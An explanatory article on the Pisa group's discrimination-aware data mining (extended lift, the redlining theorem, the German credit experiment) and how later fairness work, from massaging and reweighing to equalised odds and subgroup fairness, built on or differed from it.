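# Franco Turini and the Pisa group: their influence on algorithmic fairness research

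## How the Pisa method finds discrimination in decision records

Franco Turini is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Pisa. In 2008 he and two Pisa colleagues, Dino Pedreschi and Salvatore Ruggieri, published a method for finding illegal discrimination in records of past decisions, such as a bank's loan applications. The method searches for groups of people who share a legally protected trait, such as sex, race or age, and who fared worse than others in the same situation. The three researchers called it discrimination-aware data mining, after data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large databases. Such work now falls under algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups and how to make those decisions fairer.

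Turini came to the subject after three decades of work on programming languages. He was born in 1949, took his degree at Pisa in 1973 and worked especially on functional and logic languages, according to the *Turini Franco* page of the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab). In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and the computer derives what follows from them. Philosophie.ch's *Franco Turini* page lists several of his works on logic programming from the 1990s, including a 1995 book he edited with Krzysztof Apt. Pedreschi's field was data mining. He and Fosca Giannotti lead the KDD Lab, which the University of Pisa runs jointly with Italy's National Research Council, according to the lab's *Pedreschi Dino* page. Ruggieri, a senior member of the lab, won a prize for a 1999 doctoral thesis in theoretical computer science, according to the University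 of Pisa's *Salvatore Ruggieri* page.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini wrote the papers that set out the method together. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi et al., 2008) introduced discriminatory rules and proved a theorem about redlining, the practice of disadvantaging a group through something associated with membership, such as a postcode. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi et al., 2009) added further measures and tests of statistical significance. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri et al., 2010) is the fullest account, in which they describe their work as the first to apply data mining to the problem. *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Ruggieri et al., 2010) is the closest to Turini's old field. It feeds the mined rules into a logic program that can also model a defendant's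 reply to an accusation.

### Rules, support and confidence

In law, discrimination is direct when a rule or procedure explicitly puts a heavier burden on a protected group, and indirect when it has that effect without mentioning the protected trait, whether or not the effect is intended. A lender that refuses nearly everyone from one neighbourhood may be discriminating indirectly if most residents belong to one ethnic minority.

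Ordinary statistics can test for discrimination that an analyst already suspects, but the Pisa group wanted to find cases that nobody had thought to check. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of a lender whose records show no difference between men and women overall, although older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. An analyst can't know beforehand which subgroup to examine, so the program has to try every combination of attributes that meets a minimum frequency.

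The Pisa method finds discrimination with classification rules, which are statements of the form "if these attributes hold, then this decision". Two numbers, support and confidence, describe each rule. Suppose that 40 of a bank's 1,000 applications come from women who want a car loan, and that the bank refuses 10 of them. The rule "if the applicant is a woman and wants a car loan, then refusal" has a support of 1%, because 10 of the 1,000 records fit the whole rule. Its confidence is 25%, because the bank refused 10 of the 40 applications that meet the rule's conditions.

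### From the records to a flagged rule

The analyst begins by listing the protected groups. A group can be defined by a single attribute value, such as "female", or by a combination of several, such as "pregnant women" or "ethnic minority in a disadvantaged neighbourhood". Ruggieri and colleagues insisted on including combinations because people can suffer discrimination for several traits together that none of them would cause alone. Combinations of listed groups also count as protected, so an analyst who lists women and older people has also listed older women.

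A standard algorithm then finds every combination of attribute values whose support reaches a minimum that the analyst has set, and the program turns each combination that includes a decision into a rule. It splits the rule's conditions in two. The part A holds everything on the protected list. The rest, B, is the context, for instance "applicants for a used-car loan". With C for the decision, the rule reads A,B→C. The program looks up the same rule without A and divides one confidence by the other:

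extended lift = conf(A,B→C) / conf(B→C)

If 25% of all applicants in New York City get a bad credit rating and 75% of black applicants there do, the extended lift is 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, α, and the program flags every rule whose extended lift reaches it. The threshold represents the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment, but the mathematics doesn't determine where that boundary lies.

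Ruggieri and colleagues show that the ratio also equals the protected group's share of the people refused in a context, divided by its share of everyone in that context. This ties the ratio to the law, because legal texts often describe discrimination as the over-representation of a group among those who lose out.

With a yes-or-no decision, the ratio for one outcome can look harmless while the ratio for the other is large. In one context in the paper's test data, 84.6% of the protected group had good credit, compared with 96.3% of everyone, a ratio of 0.88. But 15.4% of the protected group had bad credit, compared with 3.7% of everyone, a ratio of 4.15. The Pisa group therefore defined a stronger version of the test that computes the ratio for both outcomes and uses the larger.

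### The redlining theorem

As Pedreschi and colleagues argued in 2008, deleting protected attributes from a database does not remove discrimination, because other attributes can stand in for them. Deleting them does make the discrimination harder to see. Using the theorem, an auditor who has no record of anyone's race can still calculate a minimum refusal rate for a racial group by combining the decision records with outside information, such as a census.

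Let D be an apparently neutral condition, such as living in a certain neighbourhood. A, B and C mean what they did before. The theorem needs four quantities:

- γ = conf(D,B→C), the refusal rate among people in the context who meet condition D
- δ = conf(B→C), the refusal rate in the whole context
- β1, a lower bound on conf(A,B→D), the share of the protected group in the context who meet D
- β2, a lower bound on conf(D,B→A), the share of the people meeting D in the context who belong to the protected group

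The decision records supply γ and δ, and the outside source supplies β1 and β2. The refusal rate of the protected group, conf(A,B→C), is then at least

f(γ) = (β1/β2)(β2 + γ − 1)

and dividing f(γ) by δ gives a lower bound on the extended lift.

The paper's New York example, which uses invented figures, shows why this works. In the city as a whole, 25% of applicants get a bad credit rating, which counts here as a refusal. In one neighbourhood the figure is 95%, and 80% of the residents are black. If 100 people from the neighbourhood apply, 80 of them black, the lender refuses 95 and accepts 5. Even if all 5 successful applicants are black, the lender has refused 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 93.75%. The formula gives the same result. The protected group is black people who live in this neighbourhood, so all of its members meet D and β1 is 1, and f(0.95) = (1/0.8)(0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.9375.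 Dividing by the city's rate gives 0.9375/0.25 = 3.75, so black residents of the neighbourhood are refused at least 3.75 times as often as applicants in the city as a whole.

The example establishes that a mostly black neighbourhood carries a burden that the rest of the city does not. It doesn't prove that black residents do worse than their neighbours, because the same head count shows that the lender refused at least 15 of the 20 applicants who are not black. Nor does it give a rate for black New Yorkers in general, most of whom may live elsewhere. The bound also assumes that the census share holds among credit applicants, who may differ from the neighbourhood's residents as a whole.

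If members of the protected group also live outside the neighbourhood, β1 falls below 1 and affects the result. A lender's harsh treatment of a postcode is weak evidence of how it treats a minority if only 1% of that minority lives there.

### The German credit experiment

Ruggieri and colleagues tested the method on the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank customers, each labelled as having good or bad credit. They treated four groups as protected: women who were married, divorced or separated ("non-single" in the paper), people over about 52, foreign workers, and people who were unemployed or were unskilled non-residents. The program produced about 1.45 million rules that named a protected group with a minimum support of 1%, and 20 million at 0.3%. Once a standard algorithm had found the frequent combinations, extracting and checking the rules at 1% took less than a minute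 on a desktop computer.

Many of the rules describe modest differences. Among customers whose savings the bank did not know, 27% of non-single women had bad credit, 1.52 times the average for all such customers. In the paper's most striking example, every older non-single woman who wanted a used-car loan had bad credit, compared with 16.5% of all the people who wanted one, an extended lift of 6.06. The rule has a support of 0.3%.

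To test the redlining theorem, the Pisa group hid the protected attributes and tried to infer them. One context consisted of long-settled customers with a critical credit history, low savings and no checking account. Of these customers, 2.7% had bad credit, but the figure was 16.7% among those aged 30 or under. If an auditor knows from another source that 95% of these young people are non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women in the context are young, the theorem implies that non-single women have a rate of bad credit at least 3.19 times the context's average. In the hidden data, the actual rate was 3.37 times the average.

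That close fit depends on very good information. If the auditor can vouch for only 90% instead of 95%, the bound falls from 3.19 to 1.93. An error of the same relative size in the 70% figure lowers the bound only to 3.03.

The background knowledge in the experiment was also far richer than any auditor could expect. The researchers took it from the dataset itself, with the protected attributes still in place. At 1% support it came to 2.1 million rules, although they thought a few thousand would be realistic. With all the background rules available at 0.3% support, the program could infer 390 discriminatory rules with a ratio of at least 4. When it could use only background rules with three conditions or fewer, the highest ratio was 2.45, reached by two rules. The second result is probably the better guide to practice, because published statistics seldom cross-tabulate a population by more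 than a few attributes at once.

The inference is easier when a protected trait has only two values. In one context, 90% of all customers had good credit, as did 100% of those who were not foreign workers. If half the customers were foreign workers, then 20% of the foreign workers had bad credit, twice the average rate. An auditor who knows the share of foreign workers only to within half a percentage point can still show that their rate of bad credit is at least 1.62 times the average.

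### Three women and twenty million rules

The used-car rule, with its ratio of 6.06, has a support of 0.3%, which is three customers in a file of 1,000 people. Another rule in the paper, with a ratio of 9, comes from 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their job, of whom two had bad credit, both over 52. If each of the three used-car customers had the average 16.5% risk of bad credit, all three would end up with it about once in 220 tries. That would be mildly interesting in a study designed to test this one group, but a search through 20 million rules is bound to produce many coincidences of this size.

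Raising the minimum support removes the smallest samples, but also the small niches that the method is meant to find. A better approach, from a 2009 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues, is to compute the measures from a two-by-two table of group against outcome and apply standard statistical tests for proportions, so that an analyst can set aside a rule whose difference could easily be chance. This addresses the small samples but not the number of comparisons. A test at the usual 5% level lets through about one in twenty of the rules with no real difference behind them, and 5% of 1.45 million is more than 70,000.

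The group's other response was to make a weaker claim about the rules. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) call the top-ranked rules only prima facie evidence, which an analyst has to review by hand. The ranking matters a lot because nobody can review more than the top few hundred rules, and it depends heavily on the measure used.

Let p1 be the refusal rate for the protected group in a context, p2 the rate for everyone else in that context, and p the rate for the whole context. Extended lift compares p1 with p, while the alternatives compare p1 with p2. The two comparisons differ most when the protected group makes up most of the context, because p then mostly reflects the group's own refusal rate. The right-hand column below uses a context in which the protected group is 90% of the people, with refusal rates of 50% for the group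 and 5% for the rest.

| Measure | Formula | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Extended lift | p1/p | 1.10 |
| Risk ratio | p1/p2 | 10 |
| Odds ratio | p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1)) | 19 |
| Risk difference | p1−p2 | 0.45 |
| Selection rate | (1−p1)/(1−p2) | 0.53 |

All of these measures agree on whether the protected group is worse off, but not on where it is worst off. On the German data, with a minimum support of 2%, the rule with the highest risk ratio (9.5) did not make the top 1,000 by extended lift. According to the 2012 paper, British law refers to the risk difference, the EU's Court of Justice has leaned towards the risk ratio, and American courts mainly use the selection rate. The risk ratio and the selection rate produced the least similar lists of any pair compared in the paper, so a European and an American auditor could see largely different rules from the same file.

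A defendant may also accept the figures and offer an innocent explanation for them. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, illustrates how the Pisa group handled this with the example of an employer who rejects 58% of the women who apply. The employer also rejects 81% of applicants who cannot drive a truck, and 91% of the women cannot. If the job really requires driving a truck, the requirement accounts for nearly all of the women's rejections, and the program can search for such a rule. A court must still decide whether the requirement is genuine. The defence can also object that a group average mixes people with very different skills, which the slides present as a harder problem. The group later developed a method that compares similar individuals.

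### What was wrong with the German data

Another weakness of the experiment, which the authors could not have known about in 2010, is that the data was miscoded. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, which used German-language sources to establish what the codes meant. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, now carries a corrected version, and its entry, *South German Credit* (2019), cites "severe errors" in the old version's coding.

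The examples about women are the most affected. Single men and non-single women share one code in the file, so that code doesn't show a customer's sex. Ruggieri and colleagues worked from a description that gave the two groups separate codes, and both labels must have been wrong. The three older women who wanted used cars may have been men. The non-single women in the redlining test may also have been men, but the calculation still holds, because 3.19 is a valid lower bound for 3.37 whatever the code means.

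The archive's entry has a yes-or-no field for foreign workers but no explanation of what, if anything, was wrong in the old version. If the old labels were reversed, the rule about foreign workers would actually be about German workers. The examples need to be rerun on the corrected file before anyone relies on them.

Another problem is that Ruggieri and colleagues treated the label of good or bad credit as the bank's decision to grant or deny a loan. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the label records whether the customer kept to the credit contract, and the sample comes from credits that the bank granted between 1973 and 1975, so it contains no refusals. In the 2010 paper, they also analyse 827 loans from another bank where the outcome was explicitly based on repayment, and they say that those data contain no discriminatory decision to discover. The rules can still warn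 a lender against statistical discrimination, which means judging applicants by the average record of their group. The same applies to the German results.

Bad credits are heavily over-represented in the sample too, at 300 of the 1,000, so the percentages in the rules are not the rates of any real bank. This over-sampling distorts the extended lift and the risk ratio but not the odds ratio, which is a practical reason to use the wider set of measures in the 2009 paper.

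This does not affect the definitions or the theorem, which hold for any table of records, but it means the best-known test file could not show whether the method finds discrimination by real decision-makers. Turini later worked on that question. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, looked for gender bias in the assessment of research projects, using rule mining to find suspicious contexts and statistical regression to test them. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* (2016), Ruggieri and Turini wrote that practitioners and legal scholars would accept such methods only if researchers supplied case studies and better-developed procedures.

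## How other researchers turned discovery into prevention

The Pisa method finds discrimination in decisions that people have already made. If a bank trains a program on those decisions, the program will learn to repeat any discrimination in them. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands and at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Spain, developed ways to prevent this. The Tarragona researchers built directly on the Pisa method, while the Eindhoven researchers took much less from it.

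### Massaging and reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, worked in Eindhoven on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled records how to label new ones. They measured discrimination as a difference in acceptance rates:

discrimination = acceptance rate of the favoured group − acceptance rate of the protected group

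Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination as the risk difference, computed once for the whole dataset instead of in each context, so their measure can miss discrimination that affects only a subgroup. They also allowed for only one protected attribute with two values, and left groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as black women, for later work.

Their running example has ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a difference of 40 percentage points. One remedy, massaging, changes some of the decisions in the training data. The number of changes needed in each group is

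M = discrimination × women × men / all applicants = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1

A program first estimates every applicant's chance of acceptance. Massaging then relabels the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40%) as accepted and the accepted man with the lowest (69%) as rejected, which leaves three acceptances in each group. Kamiran and Calders chose borderline cases because changing them should reduce accuracy the least.

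Correcting discrimination on one attribute can worsen it on another. Here, the woman is a native and the man is not. The employer had accepted five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives. In the data after the swap, all six natives are accepted and none of the four non-natives are.

Reweighing gives each record a weight instead of changing the decisions. In a hiring dataset where half the applicants are women and the employer accepted 60% of all applicants, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records if sex made no difference. If they make up only 20%, each accepted woman gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

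| Group | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

With the weights, men and women both have an acceptance rate of three in five. The gap between natives and non-natives grows again, though by less, from 58 points to 70.

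For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicated some records and dropped others until the four groups had the right sizes. They either chose the records at random or, in what they called preferential sampling, picked borderline cases.

### What the repairs achieved

Kamiran and Calders first tested the effect of simply deleting the protected attribute. They trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year in Census Income, a dataset of 48,842 people. The tree predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, by 16.48 percentage points when it could use sex and 16.65 when it could not. On Dutch census data, deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

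Preferential sampling cut the Census Income gap to 3.32 points, while the tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. In that run the tree could still use sex when making predictions, which Kamiran and Calders would rather avoid, but they report very similar results without it. The loss of accuracy is small but not trivial. Always guessing "low income" would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost nearly a fifth of its advantage over that baseline. Picking borderline cases still limited the loss, since by the paper's formula, changing predictions at random would have lowered accuracy by at least 3 points for the same reduction in the gap.

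Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels. If those labels are biased, a fairer prediction can count as a mistake, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is then debatable. Like the German credit data, Census Income records what happened to people rather than what anyone decided about them. The experiment shows that the method can shrink a gap between men and women, whatever caused it.

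Part of a gap may have an innocent explanation, and the Eindhoven researchers soon developed a version of massaging that allows for this. *Algorithmic Bias*, a 2016 tutorial by Sara Hajian, Francesco Bonchi and Carlos Castillo, illustrates it with a university that accepts 41% of men and 19% of women. Most women apply to a competitive programme, which accepts 25% of men and 15% of women, while most men apply to an easier one, which accepts 45% of men and 35% of women. If each programme accepted both sexes at the midpoint of its two rates, the university would still accept 36% of men and 24% of women. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the 22-point gap, and massaging within each programme removes the other 10. The programmes work much like the Pisa group's contexts, except that the analyst has to choose them in advance.

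### What Eindhoven took from Pisa

Kamiran and Calders trace the problem of discrimination-aware classification to two of their own 2009 papers. The abstract of one, *Classifying without discriminating*, starts from biased training data and legal requirements, and mentions no earlier research. Abstracts rarely do, so this is weak evidence about whether the 2008 Pisa article prompted the work.

In 2011, Kamiran and Calders listed "discrimination-aware data mining", the Pisa group's name for the subject, among their keywords. They cited four Pisa papers on detection and called their own work a logical next step, but they did not use the Pisa group's rules, extended lift or redlining theorem. Most likely, the Eindhoven group developed its methods largely on its own and then placed them in a field that the Pisa group had named.

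In 2011, Binh Thanh Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed relabelling people whom a comparison with similar applicants had identified as victims of discrimination. Kamiran and Calders thought this was very close to their own method, massaging. The big difference was that massaging stops once the overall gap is gone, while the Pisa method continues until it has removed every inconsistency in how similar applicants are treated. Kamiran and Calders thought the Pisa method was probably better legally, but doubted whether a classifier trained on the relabelled data would be free of discrimination. They also suggested building on the Pisa method to allow for legitimate differences, such as a driver's past accidents.

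### Tarragona: changing the records behind the rules

The work of Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer is much more closely connected with Pisa. Pedreschi co-advised Hajian's doctoral thesis in Tarragona, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013). The thesis's methods start from the Pisa group's flagged rules and change the training data until those rules fall below the threshold. Hajian adapted this idea from "rule hiding" in privacy research, which keeps sensitive patterns out of published data.

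Direct rule protection lowers a rule's extended lift. Suppose that 50 women and 50 men apply for a loan, and that the bank refuses 25 of the women and 10 of the men. The refusal rate is 50% for women and 35% for everyone, an extended lift of 1.43. With a threshold of 1.2, Hajian's thesis offers two ways to clear the rule:

- Record some accepted men as women. Ten such changes lower the women's refusal rate to 25 in 60, and the extended lift to 1.19.
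- Record some accepted men as refused. Seven such changes raise the overall refusal rate to 42%, and the extended lift is again 1.19.

The program alters the records where a change affects the fewest other rules. Indirect rule protection makes the same kinds of change until the redlining theorem's lower bound falls below the threshold. In a hiring example, it changes acceptances to rejections for native workers who live outside the suspect postcode.

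Rule generalization builds on the Pisa group's way of modelling a defendant's reply. Suppose an employer in New York rejects most foreign workers and says that the reason is their lack of experience. The program accepts this explanation if two conditions hold, with d set to 0.9 in the main experiments:

- at least a share d of the foreign applicants have little experience
- the rejection rate for all applicants with little experience is at least d times the rate for foreign workers

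If only the first condition holds, the program changes rejections of experienced foreign workers to acceptances until the second holds too. If the first fails, this method doesn't work, so the program uses direct rule protection instead.

Hajian tested the methods on the German credit data and on the training part of the Adult dataset (also called Census Income). The protected groups in the Adult data were women and people aged 30 or under, and 274 of 5,092 rules had an extended lift of at least 1.2. Both forms of direct rule protection cleared every flagged rule in both datasets. The table shows the side effects, measured as the share of the original rules that disappeared and the share of the resulting rules that were new.

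| Change to the data | Adult: lost | Adult: new | German credit: lost | German credit: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the protected attributes | 66.08% | 0% | 64.35% | 0% |
| Change the protected attribute | 4.16% | 4.13% | 15.44% | 13.52% |
| Change acceptances to refusals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.06% |

The comparison with deletion is less impressive than it looks. Deleting sex and age removes every rule that mentions them, so the 66% is just the share of rules that mentioned them. It doesn't measure how well a bank's classifier would work without those attributes.

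The method with the best scores is also the hardest to defend, because in the loan example it leaves the women's refusal rate at 50% and raises the men's from 20% to 34%. A classifier trained on the altered data would probably refuse more men and no fewer women. Massaging, by contrast, matches each new refusal with a new acceptance. Hajian's thesis also lists a way to turn women's refusals into acceptances, but it does so for the risk ratio and the odds ratio, which compare women with men. Extended lift compares women with the average refusal rate, which the same change would also lower. The choice of measure, which came from Pisa, therefore affected which applicants the correction disadvantaged.

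Counting rules is also a limited test of success. The rule in the loan example counts as cleared at 1.19, although women are still refused nearly one and a half times as often as men. The count leaves out any group too small to reach the minimum support, which was 2% for Adult and 5% for German credit. These scores also don't measure how a classifier trained on the altered data treats new applicants, which a bank would want to know. The German results are based on the miscoded version of the file.

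Hajian's criticism that the Eindhoven methods handle only one protected attribute is fair, since the Tarragona methods kept the Pisa group's combinations of attributes. But Hajian was wrong to object that the Eindhoven methods had no measure of how much discrimination they removed, because Kamiran and Calders report the gap between groups before and after each repair.

The second half of the thesis addresses discrimination and privacy together. A common privacy safeguard, k-anonymity, makes each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others, often by replacing exact values with broader categories. Hajian searched for categories that protect privacy and also keep every rule below the discrimination threshold. The resulting data lost little or no more quality than data protected for privacy alone.

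### A survey across four disciplines

Lawyers, economists and statisticians had studied discrimination for decades before data miners did. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) brought the methods of these fields together with those of computer science, citing 422 works. Andrea Romei was another Pisa researcher, and he and Ruggieri thank Turini for his comments.

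The fields covered by the survey all use a two-by-two table of group against outcome, and the law adds thresholds to it. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80% of the other group's is initial evidence of discrimination. Another American rule, from a case about jury selection, tests whether the number chosen from a group is more than three standard deviations below what random selection would produce. Statisticians use regression to estimate how much of a gap remains after allowing for factors such as education, but they warn that the remainder may reflect a factor nobody recorded.

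Economists ask why people discriminate. Romei and Ruggieri describe a study by Steven Levitt of 161 episodes of *Weakest Link*, a quiz show in which contestants vote each other out. Contestants who dislike a group should vote against its members in every round, while those who only expect its members to do badly should stop once they have seen them play. Levitt found the first pattern in votes against older contestants and the second in votes against Hispanic ones. A bank's loan records rarely allow such a test, because they don't show how a loan officer's view of an applicant changed.

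According to the survey, the Pisa method has two weaknesses. It groups together people with different qualifications, and it produces a long list of overlapping rules with no general account of who suffers discrimination and who doesn't.

Romei and Ruggieri also sorted prevention methods by whether they intervene in the training data, the learning algorithm, the finished model or its individual predictions. Hajian's thesis follows this classification closely. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* page for the survey lists citing papers by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues, Koray Mancuhan and Chris Clifton, and Bettina Berendt and Sören Preibusch. It also lists a 2014 paper by Ruggieri, Hajian, Kamiran and Xiangliang Zhang, so researchers from the Pisa, Tarragona and Eindhoven lines of work were collaborating by then.

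### Did the field begin in Pisa?

On his University of Pisa page, Ruggieri writes that from 2008 he introduced, with Pedreschi and Turini, the use of data mining to discover and prevent discrimination. The claim is strong for discovery, since *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), which reviews this literature, describes the 2008 article as apparently one of the first in the area.

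Ruggieri's own survey with Romei shows that prevention has a more complicated history. In 2001, Fortowsky and LaCour-Little proposed adjusting the coefficients of credit-scoring models to avoid indirect discrimination. Clifton warned in a 2003 tutorial that classifiers could discriminate by race in home loans. The Pisa group published a prevention method in 2009 that altered the confidence of the rules in a finished classifier, but researchers in Eindhoven published another, called massaging, the same year.

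Later accounts tend to date the field to about 2009. *Ethics, transparency and accountability of AI*, a web page by researchers active in the field from early on, gives that year, and *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) implies it. That date is consistent with the field starting in Pisa but doesn't prove that it did. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the Pisa group began using data mining to search for discrimination and was one of several sources of work on prevention.

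The early methods reached a wider audience through teaching. The 2016 tutorial at a leading data-mining conference in San Francisco covers massaging, reweighing and rule protection alongside newer methods from American researchers. Hajian was one of its three authors, so its coverage of the Tarragona work is not independent evidence of that work's importance. A 2018 university course reused the slides under the title *Fairness-aware data mining*.

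Papers outside data mining also cite the 2008 article, including *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) and *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019). These citations show that the authors knew of the article, but they are much weaker evidence of influence than Hajian's reuse of its measures and theorem.

By this time most researchers had turned from finding discrimination to correcting it. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) contrasts the public's interest in evidence of discrimination with the research community's focus on "providing treatment". Ruggieri and Turini had complained in 2016 that most work in their own area, discovery, offered only new algorithms and models. They also wanted case studies, better procedures, and methods that respect legal rules and ethical principles.

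In the procedure Ruggieri and Turini proposed, an analyst first separates protected attributes, decisions and legitimate reasons for a decision. The program then compares each member of the protected group with similar people inside and outside it. If the difference in treatment exceeds a threshold, which should be supported by laws or regulators, the program marks that person as discriminated against. Next, it searches for a short description of the marked people, in rules that a lawyer can read, even if a less readable description would be slightly more accurate. Finally, the analyst examines the most important rules and checks them with logistic regression, which they chose partly because legal and economic researchers already know it.

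## How the Pisa measures differ from later fairness definitions

Correcting a classifier requires a definition of fairness, and researchers did not agree on one. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) complained that papers often proposed a new measure together with a new algorithm to optimise it, which made results hard to compare. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), which Turini co-authored, reports more than 20 definitions in the literature. Three of them, statistical parity, equalised odds and individual fairness, are especially useful for comparison with the Pisa measures.

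### Acceptance rates and error rates

Statistical parity means that the people who get a favourable decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) also defined an approximate version, which for a yes-or-no decision requires the acceptance rates of two groups to differ by no more than a small amount, ε. Kamiran and Calders measured this difference and tried to reduce it.

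Equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016, compares error rates instead. A lender's true positive rate is the share of good payers whom it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of bad payers whom it accepts. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. If R is a person's group, Ŷ the decision and Y the true outcome, the two main definitions are:

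- statistical parity: P(Ŷ=1 | R=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | R=b)
- equalised odds: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, R=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, R=b), for both y=1 and y=0

These definitions can conflict with each other and with the Pisa measures. For example, suppose a bank receives 100 applications from a protected group and 100 from other people.

| Type of loan | Refusals, protected group | Refusals, others |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
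| Other loans | 15 of 80 (19%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
| All loans | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Statistical parity holds because the bank accepts 70% of each group. The Pisa method would also examine the car-loan applicants separately. The bank refuses 18 of these 40 people, or 45%, but it refuses 75% of those in the protected group, so the extended lift is 0.75/0.45 = 1.67. The protected group's refusal rate is five times that of the others. The overall acceptance rates match only because the bank refuses the others more often than the protected group for a different kind of loan.

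Now suppose that 70 people in each group would repay, and that the bank refuses 20 of these good payers in the protected group but only 10 in the other. The true positive rates are 50/70 = 71% and 60/70 = 86%. The bank also lends to 20 of the 30 bad payers in the protected group and 10 of the 30 in the other, so the false positive rates are 67% and 33%. The bank therefore violates equalised odds, and with these figures it would do so even if it treated car loans like any other loan.

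The bank in this example lends to the same number of people in each group but chooses badly in the protected group, so 20 of its 70 protected borrowers default, compared with 10 of the other 70. A later analyst could conclude that the protected group is a worse risk, although both groups were equally likely to repay. Dwork and colleagues had warned that a firm could do this deliberately, picking unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. They considered statistical parity inadequate partly because it permits this.

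Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups. To check this, a bank would need to know who would have repaid, which it never learns about the people it refuses. Researchers normally use whatever outcome the data contain. Ruggieri and colleagues warn that if that outcome is biased, the model can inherit the bias "with a false claim of fairness". The Pisa measures need only the decisions, so they are easier to apply to a bank's files, but they can't distinguish refused applicants who would have repaid from those who wouldn't.

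A lender usually can't satisfy every definition at once. Suppose that 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, and that the lender accepts 80% of the good payers and 20% of the bad ones in each group. This satisfies equalised odds. But the lender accepts 68 of every 100 applicants from the first group and 50 of every 100 from the second, so statistical parity fails. Of those accepted, 94% repay in the first group and 80% in the second, so acceptance is a better sign that an applicant will repay in the first group.

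In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that this second conflict is general. A risk score is calibrated if a given score means the same risk in every group. If groups differ in their true rates and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score can't also have equal error rates across groups. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, which was equally well calibrated across groups but had unequal false positive rates.

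### Past decisions, predictions and the law

The measures differ partly because researchers designed them for different tasks. The Pisa group started with decisions already made, often by people, while the later definitions are mostly requirements for a model's predictions. Data can satisfy parity even when a model's predictions do not. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two women and two men. One person of each sex has a favourable outcome in the data, but a model that uses a performance score predicts that outcome for one of the women and neither of the men.

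The Pisa group took its protected groups and its threshold from the law, while equalised odds is a mathematical criterion with no legal threshold. This difference is one of degree, since statistical parity is close to the American four-fifths rule, and Žliobaitė notes that researchers who work on prevention also assume that the protected groups come from the law.

### The return of the hidden niche

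The Pisa group designed its search to find niches like the car loans in the example. Dwork and colleagues recognised the same problem in 2011, pointing out that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. For example, an advertiser could show an advertisement equally often to two groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other.

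In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues called a similar problem "fairness gerrymandering". If black men, black women, white men and white women apply in equal numbers, a classifier that accepts only the black men and the white women satisfies parity for race and for sex but rejects every black woman. Their definition, subgroup fairness, applies a measure such as parity to a very large collection of subgroups, giving less weight to small ones. One program searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and another adjusts the classifier in response.

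Kearns and colleagues built their subgroups from protected traits. The Pisa group also combined protected traits, but it searched contexts unrelated to them as well, such as the type of loan. Dwork and colleagues' warning about subsets is at least as plausible a source for subgroup fairness as the Pisa work, and the resemblance is not evidence of Pisa's influence.

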